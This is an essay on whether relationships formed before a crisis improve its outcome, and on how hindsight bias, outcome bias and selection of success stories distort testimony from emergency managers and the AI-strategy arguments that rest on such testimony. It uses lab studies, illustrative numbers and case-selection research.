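# Do personal ties decide crises? Hindsight and selection bias in the evidence

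## The claim that relationships decide crises, and what it would mean to test it

Emergency managers, public health officials and other crisis professionals commonly believe that relationships formed before a crisis strongly influence how it ends. They reason that people who already know each other call sooner, explain less and believe each other faster. Writers on AI strategy now use the same idea to argue that governments, AI companies and safety researchers should get to know each other before AI causes a crisis. Much of the support for the claim comes from people who took part in a crisis and spoke about it after they knew how it had ended. The claim also has several versions, which require different evidence.

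Emergency managers have a saying that "the time to exchange business cards is before a disaster," which the consulting firm Booz Allen calls a very old adage in *Building community resilience in the digital age*. Riecker (2026) explains in *Relationships are Key to Preparedness* that emergency management agencies own few resources, so they have to get what a community needs from partner agencies, and that the value of a contact list lies in the relationships behind the phone numbers. For him, the relationship may be mere familiarity from having met a couple of times. An article in the trade magazine Government Technology, by contrast, argues that a relationship goes beyond exchanging cards and that somebody has to maintain it. *What can you bring to the table during a hazard event?* (2015), a conference talk on oil spills, credits meetings between responders and other groups with great progress,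 but adds that an academic who knows the responders is of little use to them unless he can deliver something in the eight hours they may have to decide. People who agree on the adage can therefore mean quite different things by it, and a study that counted acquaintances would not test a claim about trust.

Practitioners also make the claim about particular events. NPLI's *Meta Leadership Lessons from the Boston Marathon Bombing Response* (2018), a report from a Harvard leadership programme, described relationships among the city's emergency leaders as critical in the response to the 2013 bombing. It traced them to collaboration that began well before Boston hosted a party convention in 2004. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Fixing Emergency Management* (2025) is the transcript of a hearing held less than three weeks after flash floods killed 135 people in Texas.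 A member asked David Richardson, then acting head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), what he had learned. Richardson mentioned planning, communication and forces already in place, but the lesson he "particularly learned was personal relationships". He had come to know Nim Kidd, the emergency manager of Texas, "and it helped a lot."

### How the claim entered AI strategy

Transformative AI means AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Dafoe (2022) thought this might happen within the coming decades. Others now expect it much sooner. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that what he calls powerful AI is likely if current trends continue for another year or two, and he contrasts that speed with the slowness of legislation. Strategists use the phrase "crunch time" for the short period just before transformative AI, when they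 expect decisions to be fast and consequential. Officials and developers may then have only days to agree on something, which is too little time to learn whom to trust, so the advice is to start building relationships early.

Holden Karnofsky (2023), a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave that advice to governments. In *How major governments can help with the most important century*, he says he is nervous about most ways governments might get involved in AI, so he looks for steps with little downside. One is to build relationships with leading AI researchers and organisations, so that later crises go relatively smoothly. He gives this suggestion a single line in a list and offers no evidence for it, though a step that takes little effort and is fairly harmless needs less evidence than a demanding or risky one.

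A longer case comes from the London think tank Chatham House. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on international rules for AI may only become possible after a crisis, and that governments should prepare for that moment. They recommend, among other measures, diplomatic back-channels and networks that connect technical experts across borders. Their most relevant evidence comes from WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Public bodies and private firms shared some information through informal connections, which, they write, "might have improved agility and speed to respond". They are right to hedge, because an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a domain name, and some British hospital trusts had shut down their own systems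 because central advice did not reach them early enough.

The boldest version of the claim, about legislation, comes from *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), a Substack post by gabsherm. It argues that existing proposals, existing relationships and already trusted people determine the content of crisis laws almost entirely, and that advocates worried about AI should therefore get to know legislative staff before a "policy window" opens, meaning the brief period in which a shock makes new laws possible. The post offers three cases: the 2008 bank rescue, which grew from a three-page Treasury proposal; the 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, which drew on the recommendations of an earlier commission; and the surveillance powers that Congress passed after September 11, 2001. In each case the post documents a draft that was ready in time, but it describes no particular relationship that carried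 the draft into law. The writer also concedes that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, which outside advocates do not have, and presents the argument for preparing early as a hypothesis to test.

### What counts as a tie, and what counts as an outcome

A *personal tie* is a relationship between two named people that exists before the crisis, such as Richardson's acquaintance with Kidd. The Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, which Wilkinson and colleagues take as a model for AI, is a *formal channel*, an arrangement between offices that works for whoever holds them. When an official changes jobs, the successor inherits the formal channels but has to build new personal ties. Much of what Chatham House recommends could also be inherited, including recurring meetings and monitoring dashboards, although its list does include "established interpersonal contacts".

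In practice, personal ties and formal channels operate together. Any head of FEMA would have had to deal with Kidd, so his constant conversations with Richardson during the floods are not enough to show that their personal tie added anything. Nor can a researcher isolate the tie's effect just by controlling for the formal channel. *Perspectives of Community- and Faith-Based Organizations about Partnering with Local Health Departments* concludes from interviews that good relationships between organisations depend on the personal relationships between their representatives. If so, a tie helps keep the formal channel working, and a comparison that held the channel's quality fixed would understate the tie's effect.

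Skill is harder to separate from personal ties. *Insights on Public Health Professionals Non-technical Skills in an Emergency Response* codes relationship-building as a skill, alongside communication, which includes briefing, persuasion and negotiation. A person who is good at one of these is plausibly good at the others, and such a person will arrive at a crisis with many ties but would also have done well without them. Informants in *From Science to Policy and Practice*, a study of environmental health disasters, credited many successes to both individual "champions" and strong personal connections. Separating the two would require watching the same official deal with counterparts she knows and with ones she doesn't.

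The *crisis outcome* is what happened to the people or institutions that the crisis threatened. In Texas that means deaths, rescues and aid to survivors. It excludes how pleasant the officials found it to work together and anything the holders of a tie gained for themselves. The AI writers have different outcomes in mind. Karnofsky wants crises to go smoothly, the Chatham House paper focuses mostly on the rules that follow a crisis, and gabsherm asks whose proposals become law, which is a good outcome for the public only if the proposals are good.

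Even with a definition, people can disagree about how a crisis turned out. Richardson called the Texas response a model. At the same hearing, Representative Greg Stanton said a rule requiring the homeland security secretary to personally approve contracts above $100,000 had delayed search and rescue teams by more than 72 hours. Representative Laura Friedman, citing documents, said FEMA answered 2,613 of 16,419 calls on July 7. Richardson rejected both criticisms. Even if Stanton and Friedman were right, Richardson's tie with Kidd might still have worked exactly as he said, because the delays would have arisen inside the federal government, where knowing the Texas emergency manager was no help.

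### Four claims that sound like one

"Relationships decide crises" can mean any of the following:

1. Crises end well more often when the people in charge already have ties.
2. Ties improve crisis outcomes on average.
3. A tie decided the outcome of one particular crisis.
4. Ties that people deliberately build now will improve the outcome of a later crisis.

The claim that ties and good outcomes occur together is the easiest to test because the test doesn't have to establish causes. It requires counting crises in four groups: those with a tie and a good outcome, those with a tie and a bad outcome, and the same two without a tie. Practitioners' accounts mostly cover only the first group. They leave out the *base rate*, which is how common something is across all relevant cases, including those nobody wrote about. If officials know their counterparts in nine out of ten floods overall, then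 finding a tie in nine out of ten well-managed floods is no evidence that ties and good outcomes occur together.

Careful interviews do not avoid this problem. For *A social identity perspective on interoperability in the emergency services*, Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 British police, fire and ambulance commanders 52 times during the COVID-19 response. They found that existing relationships made it easier for responders to work together at first, and that a sense of common fate and the conduct of group leaders also helped. The interviews are good evidence of how cooperation felt to the commanders, and they suggest a mechanism. But the study has no comparable set of areas where the commanders were strangers, and working together more easily does not necessarily save more lives.

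Even if somebody filled all four boxes and found a strong association, it would not follow that ties improve outcomes. The association could come from *confounders*, third factors that produce both the tie and the good ending. Shared interests are the obvious candidate, because governments that want the same things tend to have officials who know each other and also tend to settle their disputes. The following invented figures for 100 crises show how misleading such an association can be.

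| | Ended well, with a tie | Ended well, without a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Opposed interests | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| All crises | 39 of 50 (78%) | 21 of 50 (42%) |

Ties make no difference in either of the first two rows, yet they appear to add 36 percentage points in the total. The response to the Boston Marathon bombing raises the same problem. Harvard Kennedy School's *Why Was Boston Strong* credits personal relationships with part of the response, but the same passage also credits formal coordination practices and detailed planning for annual events such as the marathon. People who plan a marathon together every year develop both relationships and a plan. Confounding can also hide a benefit. If officials cultivate ties mainly where they expect trouble, ties will be concentrated in the hardest crises, and a useful tie may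 look worthless or even harmful.

The average effect therefore depends on *counterfactuals*, or what would have happened had one thing been different. For Texas, the counterfactual is the same flood with a FEMA head who had never met Kidd. If Y(1) is the outcome of a crisis with the tie and Y(0) is its outcome without, the effect of the tie in that crisis is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of this difference over all the crises in question. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same crisis, but researchers can compare groups of crises that are alike except for the tie. The most convincing way to get such groups is a *natural experiment*, in which chance or an unrelated rule decides who has a tie. For example, a duty roster drawn up months ahead might determine which of two equally experienced officers is on call when a refinery catches fire, one of whom knows the fire chief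 while the other does not. Over enough fires, the difference in outcomes would be due to the tie.

Even if we knew the average effect of ties, we would not know whether a tie decided a particular crisis. If ties raised the share of crises that end well from 50% to 70%, and never turned a good ending into a bad one, then 70 of 100 crises with ties would end well, but 50 of those would have ended well anyway. The chance that the tie decided a crisis picked at random from the 70 would be 20/70, or about 29%. So most people who credited a tie with a good ending would be wrong, even though ties helped a good deal. Richardson may be among the minority who are right, but showing it would take evidence of what Kidd told him that he would not have told a stranger, when he told him, and what FEMA did differently as a result. Witnesses who already know the ending tend to find such links more obvious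 than they were. Congress had a chance to ask for this kind of detail when the subcommittee's chairman, Scott Perry, wondered aloud whether the governor of Texas had preferred the Coast Guard to FEMA because of a "pre-existing relationship", or because its units were more capable or closer to the flood. Richardson replied with a list of the forces on the ground, which did not answer the question.

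Even one proven case doesn't establish the average effect of personal ties. One official may get help early because a friend picks up the phone, while another accepts a friend's reassurance and skips a check. These effects can cancel out.

AI strategists need the claim that deliberately building ties helps in a crisis, and this claim depends on the most conditions. Someone must create the tie, both people must still be in relevant posts when the crisis comes, and a tie made on purpose must work as well as the ones researchers have studied. The Boston relationships grew out of years of shared work, and a few introductory meetings may produce weaker ones. Turnover alone can take away much of the benefit. If two officials each have a 50% chance of still being in post, independent of each other, both will be there one time in four. A tie that would improve the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage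 points during the crisis therefore has an expected benefit of only 5 points on the day they first meet. gabsherm lists American bodies that have been restructured, gone dormant or been dissolved, including the AI Safety Institute and a cyber safety review board, which gives some idea of how quickly the relevant posts can change.

A direct test would compare people whom a programme introduced to each other with similar people it did not introduce, and follow both groups through later crises. Studying ties that formed on their own is a poor substitute, because it could overestimate or underestimate the effect of such introductions. Existing ties tend to join people who would have cooperated anyway. A programme could instead target pairs with no other reason to trust each other, such as safety officials in rival states, whose ties might be much harder to build but might also matter more.

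## How knowing the outcome changes what witnesses say

When David Richardson credited his relationship with Nim Kidd, he already knew how the Texas floods had ended. He could only infer what the relationship had added, so he may have been sincere and still wrong. Experiments since the 1970s show that knowing the outcome changes such inferences, and even how people describe a group they have just worked in.

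### Judging events and decisions by how they turned out

*Hindsight bias* is judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was because one knows it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975) by giving people short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asking how likely each of four endings had been. He told some readers no ending. He told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened, so most of these readers learned a false ending. Readers who were told no ending gave a British victory about a one in three chance. Those who were told the British had won put the chance at more than half, and they also differed on which details in the passage had mattered. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the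 ending, but their estimates still leaned towards it.

*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. The statistic d is the gap between the averages of two groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a smaller average, d = 0.39. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will rate it as more likely than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

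Hindsight bias can also make relationships seem unimportant. After a standoff ends peacefully, that outcome may seem inevitable, which makes the friendship between the two negotiators seem unnecessary. The direction of the bias probably depends on what the witness already believes. After a success, an official who thinks that relationships decide crises will find it significant that she knew her counterpart, much as Fischhoff's readers gave more weight to the details that fitted the ending they were given.

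*Outcome bias* is judging a decision or process by its outcome rather than by what was known at the time. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) reported five studies of it. In one case, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking as better when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew everything the doctor had known. When asked, students said that the outcome should not affect such ratings. In *Outcomes affect evaluations of decision quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the first study with 692 people and found an effect of d = 0.77, larger than the original.

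Suppose an official takes a friend's word that a dam is safe and skips the inspection. If the dam holds, colleagues may later describe the decision as trust that saved several hours, but if it fails, the same decision looks like favouritism. Whether the friendship was useful depends on how reliable the friend's word was in general, which can't be determined from either outcome.

### Groups told at random that they had done well

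Fischhoff's readers and Baron and Hershey's students judged other people, but crisis witnesses usually testify about a team they belonged to. *Attribution of the "causes" of performance* (Staw, 1974), a working paper that became a journal article in 1975, reports an experiment on how people judge their own team. Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, had 60 students work in small groups for half an hour on a financial puzzle. He then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly, so the feedback had nothing to do with their work.

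Members who heard that their group had done well described it as more cohesive, with better communication and more influence among its members. They also rated their fellow members and themselves more favourably, although they had not performed better. The feedback came after the work was over, so nothing that happened in the groups could explain the difference.

Staw was criticising organisational researchers who had asked members of successful and unsuccessful groups about cohesiveness and influence, found higher ratings in the successful groups, and sometimes inferred that these qualities caused success. Staw's results suggested that the members might have been reporting their own theories of what a good group is like. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Performance-Cue Bias* (Moody, 2005) describes a companion experiment that supports this reading. Another 60 students only read and listened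 to an account of a group doing the task, and their ratings varied with the stated result just as the members' ratings had. They had no experience of the group, so they must have relied on general beliefs about successful teams.

The students may only have been agreeing with the experimenter, who had told them how good the group was. To test this, Martell, Guzzo and Willis (1995), in *A Methodological and Substantive Note on the Performance-Cue Effect in Ratings*, had people watch a work group without telling them how well it had performed, so that they formed their own impressions of it. They concluded that the effect is real and probably comes from a systematic response bias, in which people who think a group did well are more willing to say that it behaved as good groups do, whether or not they remember it doing so.

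A more serious doubt is that people who have known each other for 30 minutes have little to go on except the feedback. Downey, Chacko and McElroy addressed this in a 1979 replication that included groups with a shared history. McElroy (1979) reports in *The Attribution Process and Organization Research* that the feedback again strongly affected the ratings, and that a shared history did not reduce the effect. History affected only how motivated members said they were. This is evidence against the idea that familiarity makes people immune to the feedback, but it can't rule out a modest reduction, and student groups have much less shared history than people who have spent a career together.

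McElroy then ran his own experiment with 164 students, in which groups made elaborate paper spacecraft for an imaginary government contract. In each group two students folded, two observed, and a fifth, secretly working for McElroy, acted as leader. After the first five-minute production period, the experimenter looked over the craft and, following a schedule fixed in advance, told the group that it was either among the best so far or near the bottom. The praised groups had made an average of 3.60 acceptable craft and the others 3.05, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The praised groups had also lost slightly more imaginary money. The students then rated their groups as follows.

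| What members rated | Told they did well | Told they did badly | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' ability | 24.47 | 21.03 | 0.72 |
| Satisfaction with supervision | 49.29 | 46.42 | 0.59 |
| How well the leader structured the work | 28.19 | 24.01 | 0.56 |
| Leader's consideration for members | 30.93 | 27.77 | 0.55 |
| Satisfaction with co-workers | 47.90 | 46.08 | 0.39 |
| Cohesiveness | 27.95 | 26.33 | 0.36 |
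| Members' motivation | 18.91 | 18.05 | 0.33 |
| Satisfaction with the work | 39.55 | 38.26 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Communication | 16.71 | 16.24 | 0.09 (not significant) |

The scales differ in length, so rows can be compared only on the last column, which is approximated from McElroy's test statistics. The leader ratings are the most striking, because the leaders followed a script that did not depend on the feedback and had finished the first round before it arrived. One remark from the experimenter still changed how considerate they seemed by more than half a standard deviation. An official who recalls after a success how steady and generous her counterpart was may be making the same mistake.

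Ratings of cohesiveness, the closest of these measures to a personal tie, changed less, and ratings of communication hardly changed. McElroy's participants could still detect real differences in communication: members of groups where everyone planned the work together rated it at 17.98, against 14.90 in groups where the leader limited discussion (d of about 0.73). McElroy's result is a single failure to find an effect on communication that Staw had found, but it suggests that testimony about who talked to whom deserves more trust than testimony about how good the people were.

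Moody's meta-analysis supports a similar distinction. Across 43 comparisons with 4,013 participants, being told that performance was good rather than bad shifted responses by an average of d = 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.77). The effect was 0.86 for ratings of groups and 0.52 for ratings of leaders. General evaluations shifted by 0.98, but reports of particular behaviour by only 0.52. That is still a sizeable distortion, and it extended to reports of behaviour that had not occurred. All the studies used undergraduates in laboratories, so the exact figures may not apply to officials, but the direction probably does, because it was consistent across videotapes, written accounts and live groups.

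Distortions of this size would make it unreliable to fill in the four boxes from the previous section by asking people about their crises afterwards. Suppose there were 100 crises, 50 of which ended well, and relationships were equally strong in successes and failures. One official rates the relationships in each crisis, and knowing the outcome makes the ratings for successes average 0.86 standard deviations higher than those for failures. If we count every rating above the overall average as a strong relationship, and ratings follow a bell curve, we will find strong relationships in about 33 of the 50 successes and only 17 of the 50 failures. A survey could therefore show an association between strong relationships and success where none existed.

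Interviewers and journalists also know how the crisis ended, so they can make the same error. An article from the American Management Association quotes the business writer Phil Rosenzweig on the halo effect, in which an overall impression shapes specific judgements. The article raises the question of whether the technology company Cisco changed as drastically overnight as its critics suggested, or whether the critics were reacting to its results. A case-study writer who chooses a well-handled disaster and asks the responders what went right can add her own bias to theirs.

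Some of what people report after a success may still be true. A group can become more cohesive because it succeeds. The meta-analysis *The Relation Between Group Cohesiveness and Performance* examined studies that had measured both more than once, and suggested that the more direct effect runs from performance to cohesiveness. Two officials who get through a terrible week together may well become close friends. If they later remember having been close all along, they are honestly describing a real friendship but are wrong about when it began. A friendship that began during the crisis can't support the advice to form ties beforehand.

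### Why memoirists credit relationships

Staw's students had little to gain from their answers, but people who write memoirs or give interviews about a crisis often have more to gain. Crediting a relationship is attractive because part of the credit goes to the person who built it. For example, "he trusted me" reflects well on the author in a way that "the hotline worked" does not.

People claim credit for shared success, though perhaps less when they share it with a friend. McElroy's literature review cites an experiment by Wolosin, Sherman and Till (1973) in which pairs worked on cooperative tasks. Participants tended to credit themselves when their pair did unexpectedly well and to blame their partner when it did unexpectedly badly. Other experiments in the review found this tendency to be weaker between friends. If the same holds for officials, a memoirist will share credit with a friend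 after a success and protect the friend after a failure. Both habits make personal ties look more helpful than they are, because a loyal writer leaves out the cases where a friend's advice made things worse.

A person who has spent years on a relationship also has a reason to believe that it was worth it. Eyster, Li and Ridout (2022), in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, model how people justify choices that turned out to be mistakes. Their example is Bob, who pays $100 for a basketball ticket and then drives to the game through a snowstorm, though he would have stayed at home had the ticket been free. By going, and by persuading himself that he loves basketball, Bob avoids admitting that he should not have bought the ticket. In the model, people maximise

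(1 − γ) × material utility + γ × rationalisation utility,

where material utility is what they actually get out of their choices. Rationalisation utility measures how close those choices come to the best available ones, judged by whatever preferences the person has adopted to justify them. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, is how much he cares about justifying himself. With the numbers in the example, Bob drives to the game if γ is above one sixth.

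Eyster and colleagues predict that people will do this only where some plausible preference or belief could justify the earlier choice. Bob can exaggerate his love of basketball, but if he had bought a financial option that was now worthless, he could not persuade himself that losing money was good. Relationships are more like basketball, because nobody can look up what ten years of dinners with a foreign minister were worth. A diplomat whose dinners achieved nothing could therefore still believe they were useful. The model is a theory of choice and has not been tested on diplomats, but it implies that the people who put the most effort into building ties may be poor judges of whether those ties helped.

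Keeping access is another motive, mainly for people who still need their contacts. FEMA will have to work with Texas in the next flood, and Richardson would have had little to gain by telling Congress that knowing Kidd had made no difference. A retired official may want to go on consulting, and a journalist may want the next interview. Writers also need a story, and two people who distrust each other, become friends and avert a disaster make a better one than a clause in a mutual aid agreement that sent 40 helicopters where they were needed. An editor who cuts the clause and keeps the friendship changes the apparent cause of the outcome without adding anything false.

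Other motives lead people to understate ties. An official who relied on a private line to an adversary may have to keep it secret, or may fear that readers will think the adversary manipulated him. Emergency managers who want money for training and equipment have reason to emphasize those instead. A vain author can credit his own skill and leave out a friend who helped. These motives are probably strongest in confidential diplomacy, where a friendship can be embarrassing, and weakest in a speech to fellow emergency managers, who already believe that relationships matter.

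### What participants know and outsiders don't

Defenders of testimony can reply that much of a relationship's influence leaves no record. A log may show that a governor called a general at 2 a.m. and that troops moved at 3, but not that the general was about to refuse and changed his mind because he had never known the governor to exaggerate. Only the general knows this, so discarding testimony in such cases would bias the evidence against relationships.

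The reply is right about what participants can observe but less convincing about what they can infer. The general can tell us what he thought at 2:15, subject to the usual failures of memory, but he has to guess, like everyone else, whether he would have agreed with a stranger by 2:30. What he remembers thinking before the call is much better evidence than his later opinion that the friendship saved the city.

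Defenders can also say that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem, because colleagues of ten years have seen each other succeed and fail many times, and one more outcome should change their opinion of each other only slightly. The history result from Downey, Chacko and McElroy weighs against this, but researchers have barely tested the argument. Only two of the 32 experimental manipulations in Moody's review involved people who already knew the person or group they were rating. Moody found effects of 0.60 for participants and 0.68 for observers, a difference that could easily be chance, so taking part gave no clear protection. McElroy expected observers to be more objective than participants, but in the few cases where he found a difference, participants were more objective.

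There are also reasons to expect a bigger effect outside the laboratory. An experimenter's remark about paper spacecraft is a much weaker signal than the news that a city survived. Memoirists also write years afterwards, when they have forgotten more of the details that might correct a general impression. Moody's six comparisons with a delay between observation and rating showed a somewhat smaller effect than those without (0.40 against 0.68), but the difference was not significant, and no laboratory delay comes close to a decade.

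The best defence of these witnesses is that outcomes outside the laboratory carry information. Staw assigned his feedback at random, so anyone who thought better of the group because of it was making a mistake. But if good teams do handle crises better, an official who learns that a crisis ended well should think somewhat better of the team. Her praise still isn't useful as evidence, because she inferred the team's quality from the outcome. A reader who takes her praise as further proof that the team produced the outcome is counting the outcome twice. She can add only what she knew about the team before the result came in.

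### What to ask of any testimony

The value of a statement as evidence depends on its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the previous section's example, the tie was decisive in 20 of the 70 successes with ties, or 29%. Suppose officials praise the relationship in 80% of the cases where it was decisive and 60% of those where it wasn't. They will then praise 16 decisive ties and 30 others, so praise raises the chance that a tie was decisive from 29% to only 35%. Now suppose a specific kind of detail, such as a message from the time in which the counterpart shares something he had refused to send through official channels, turns up in 40% of the decisive cases and 5% of the others. Finding one would raise the chance from 29% to 76%. All of these percentages are invented, but vague praise is bound to be weak evidence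 if nearly everyone offers it after a success.

It therefore matters when a witness first gave an account. Davidson and colleagues interviewed British commanders during the COVID-19 response, when the commanders could not have known how the pandemic would end. Their remarks about existing relationships are thus more valuable than the same remarks in a memoir. A diary entry or dated email from the time has the same advantage, and historians can sometimes check a memoir against such records.

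They should also ask what the witness knew about the outcome when interviewed, since even an early witness may already know it. Richardson testified within weeks of the floods, but he already knew the death toll. Conversely, someone who left the crisis team halfway through and speaks years later may have a fairly clear memory of how things stood on the day he left. But he will have read the newspapers since, and Fischhoff's second experiment suggests that telling him to ignore what he read won't help much.

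In the studies Moody reviewed, explaining rating errors to people and showing them examples did not reduce the bias and made their ratings less accurate. Asking them to list the behaviour they had seen under specific headings before rating it did reduce the bias, as did telling them to report only what they could recall vividly. Group discussion before rating removed it in one experiment. The average effect was 0.30 in the six comparisons with some kind of training and 0.70 in those without. An interviewer might therefore ask about each call in order, with its time and content, and ask only at the end whether the relationship mattered. Group discussion is riskier with real colleagues, who may agree on a flattering version of events.

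A final question is whether the witness would have told us about a tie that failed. Most people whose relationships let them down never write a memoir, so their cases are missing from the evidence. But a single witness usually had several relationships in the same crisis, and an interviewer can ask about all of them: who among the people she knew well did not pick up the phone, who gave her bad information, and which stranger was just as helpful. A witness who can answer with names has at least considered that the relationship she praises may have made no difference.

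## Finding the crises that nobody wrote about

Careful interviewing can improve the evidence about recorded crises, but it can't add crises nobody recorded. Authors and researchers often pick crises because of how they ended, which is *selection on the outcome*. A book about ten well-handled emergencies is the plainest example. A collection with many successes and a few famous disasters has the same fault, but readers are less likely to notice because both kinds of ending appear.

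### Counting all four kinds of crisis

Every crisis belongs in one of four cells. The letters stand for the number of crises in each.

| | Ended well | Ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tie | a | b |
| No tie | c | d |

The share of crises that ended well is a/(a + b) among those with ties and c/(c + d) among those without. Case collections usually report a different figure, a/(a + c), which is the share of successes that involved a tie. As with the well-managed floods, that figure is uninformative on its own. A 60% share would count in favour of ties if 30% of failures involved one, but against them if 90% did.

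Accounts of both successes and failures aren't enough either, as an invented example shows. Suppose 120 of 200 crises involve personal ties. Crises end well 60% of the time with or without ties, so ties have no effect. Authors write up 50% of the successes with ties, 20% of the successes without ties, and 5% of all failures.

| | Crises | Share that authors write up | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
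| Tie, ended well | 72 | 1/2 | 36 |
| Tie, ended badly | 48 | 1/20 | 2.4 |
| No tie, ended well | 48 | 1/5 | 9.6 |
| No tie, ended badly | 32 | 1/20 | 1.6 |

On average, someone who reads everything will find 38.4 accounts of crises with ties, of which 36 (94%) ended well, and 11.2 accounts of crises without ties, of which 9.6 (86%) ended well. Ties therefore seem to raise the rate of good outcomes by 8 percentage points.

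Both percentages are so far above 60% because authors neglect failures. The gap between them arises because authors prefer successes that include a friendship. If they had written up half of all successes, with or without ties, the reader would have seen 94% in both groups.

Selection on the outcome can also hide a real benefit. Suppose ties raise the share of crises that end well from 40% to 60%, and authors write up half of all successes and a twentieth of all failures, regardless of ties. The reader then sees success in 94% of cases with ties and 87% without, so a 20-point benefit looks like 7 points. These figures are almost the same as in the first example, where ties did nothing. Anyone who knew how often authors cover each kind of crisis could undo the distortion, in the first example by multiplying the 36 accounts by 2, the 9.6 by 5 and the rest by 20, but nobody knows those rates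 for memoirs and case studies.

### What changed when researchers added the missing cases

Political scientists used to look for the causes of fast growth in poor countries by studying Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown quickly. Governments in all five kept tight control over workers, and several scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes (1990) tested this on a much larger set of developing countries. She scored labour repression in each country from 1 (unions were free and strikes fairly common) to 4 (unions were illegal or wholly under government control, or violence against workers was very severe). She then compared the scores with growth in income per person between 1960 and 1982.

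Differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries. In the larger set they accounted for 7%, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, the figure was 1%. The apparent relationship had depended on which countries scholars looked at. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since a comparison that controlled for other causes might still support it.

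The East Asian result is a warning for crisis research. Specialists chose those countries for their location, not their growth, but East Asia was growing at 5.2% a year on average, against 1.0% in Africa, so choosing the region came close to choosing the outcome. A researcher who takes all her cases from cities with admired emergency services may make the same mistake, even if she never looks at how a particular crisis ended.

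Adding cases can also restore support for a claim. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign threats help cause revolutions. Geddes checked this in Latin American countries with a similar social structure. She found seven serious military defeats with no revolution in the next 20 years, one defeat followed by a revolution, and two revolutions without a recent defeat. She thought this cast doubt on Skocpol's argument. However, she labelled the cases with neither a defeat nor a revolution only as "all others".

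Sekhon's *Quality Meets Quantity* supplied the missing count by treating each 20-year period without a defeat or a revolution as one case. This gave about 34 cases using only the four countries that appeared nowhere else in the table, and 67 using all the countries. Revolution had followed one defeat in eight. Without a defeat, the rate was about one in 18 on the first count and one in 34 on the second. Geddes's data therefore fit the idea that defeat makes revolution more likely, but not the idea that it always leads to one. The support is weak because the one-in-eight rate rests on a single revolution, in Bolivia. Still, a sceptic who lists friendships that failed to prevent disasters is arguing as Geddes did, and needs to know how often crises between strangers ended badly.

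Business research has a similar shortage of failures. Jerker Denrell, an organisational researcher, argued in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers learn mostly from firms that survived, and that risky practices will look good among survivors even if they make no difference on average. A risky practice produces more big successes and more collapses, but the collapsed firms can no longer be observed. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes how Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders persisted after early failures and won support from sceptics, and Denrell thought that anyone would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

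Personal ties may be a risky practice in this sense, since a friend's word can save hours or, like the assurance about the dam, turn out to be wrong. Suppose ties double the standard deviation of outcomes without changing the average, and outcomes follow a bell curve. If authors write only about crises that went better than average by at least 1.5 of the standard deviations found in crises without ties, then 23% of crises with ties will qualify, compared with 7% of the others. Ties would then appear to be a sign of a well-handled crisis. They would be just as overrepresented in a collection of equally extreme disasters.

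Some celebrated successes may be due to luck. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010) looked at the companies in a small, informal sample of popular books on corporate success. A large majority had records of profitability that statistical tests could not distinguish from luck. A crisis manager's record contains far fewer results than a company's decades of accounts, so luck should be even harder to rule out.

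Warning readers about selection probably won't protect them. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people successful firms founded either only by college dropouts or only by graduates, then asked them to bet on a new firm. Those who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's company, even though they acknowledged that the examples were biased. Most were fairly or very confident in their bets.

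### When successes alone are enough

Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese translation of a 1998 article, argues that selecting cases by their outcome is the right way to test whether something is *necessary*. If no crisis can end well without a personal tie, every success must involve one. A researcher should therefore collect successes and look for one without a tie. Failures don't bear on the question, because a crisis can end badly even when a necessary condition is met.

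Dion also shows that such a test may need few cases. Suppose we begin by thinking it equally likely that ties are necessary and that they are not, and let q be the share of successes that would involve ties if they weren't necessary. After n successes in a row that all involve ties, the probability that ties are necessary is

1 / (1 + qⁿ).

If q is 0.5, four successes raise the probability from 50% to 94%, and a fifth takes it past 95%. If q is 0.9, it takes nearly 30 successes to pass 95%. In emergency management q may be high, because the heads of neighbouring agencies usually know each other whether or not it helps. Denrell gave his students the example that all successful executives brush their teeth. Toothbrushing would easily pass Dion's test, but that result would teach us nothing about management.

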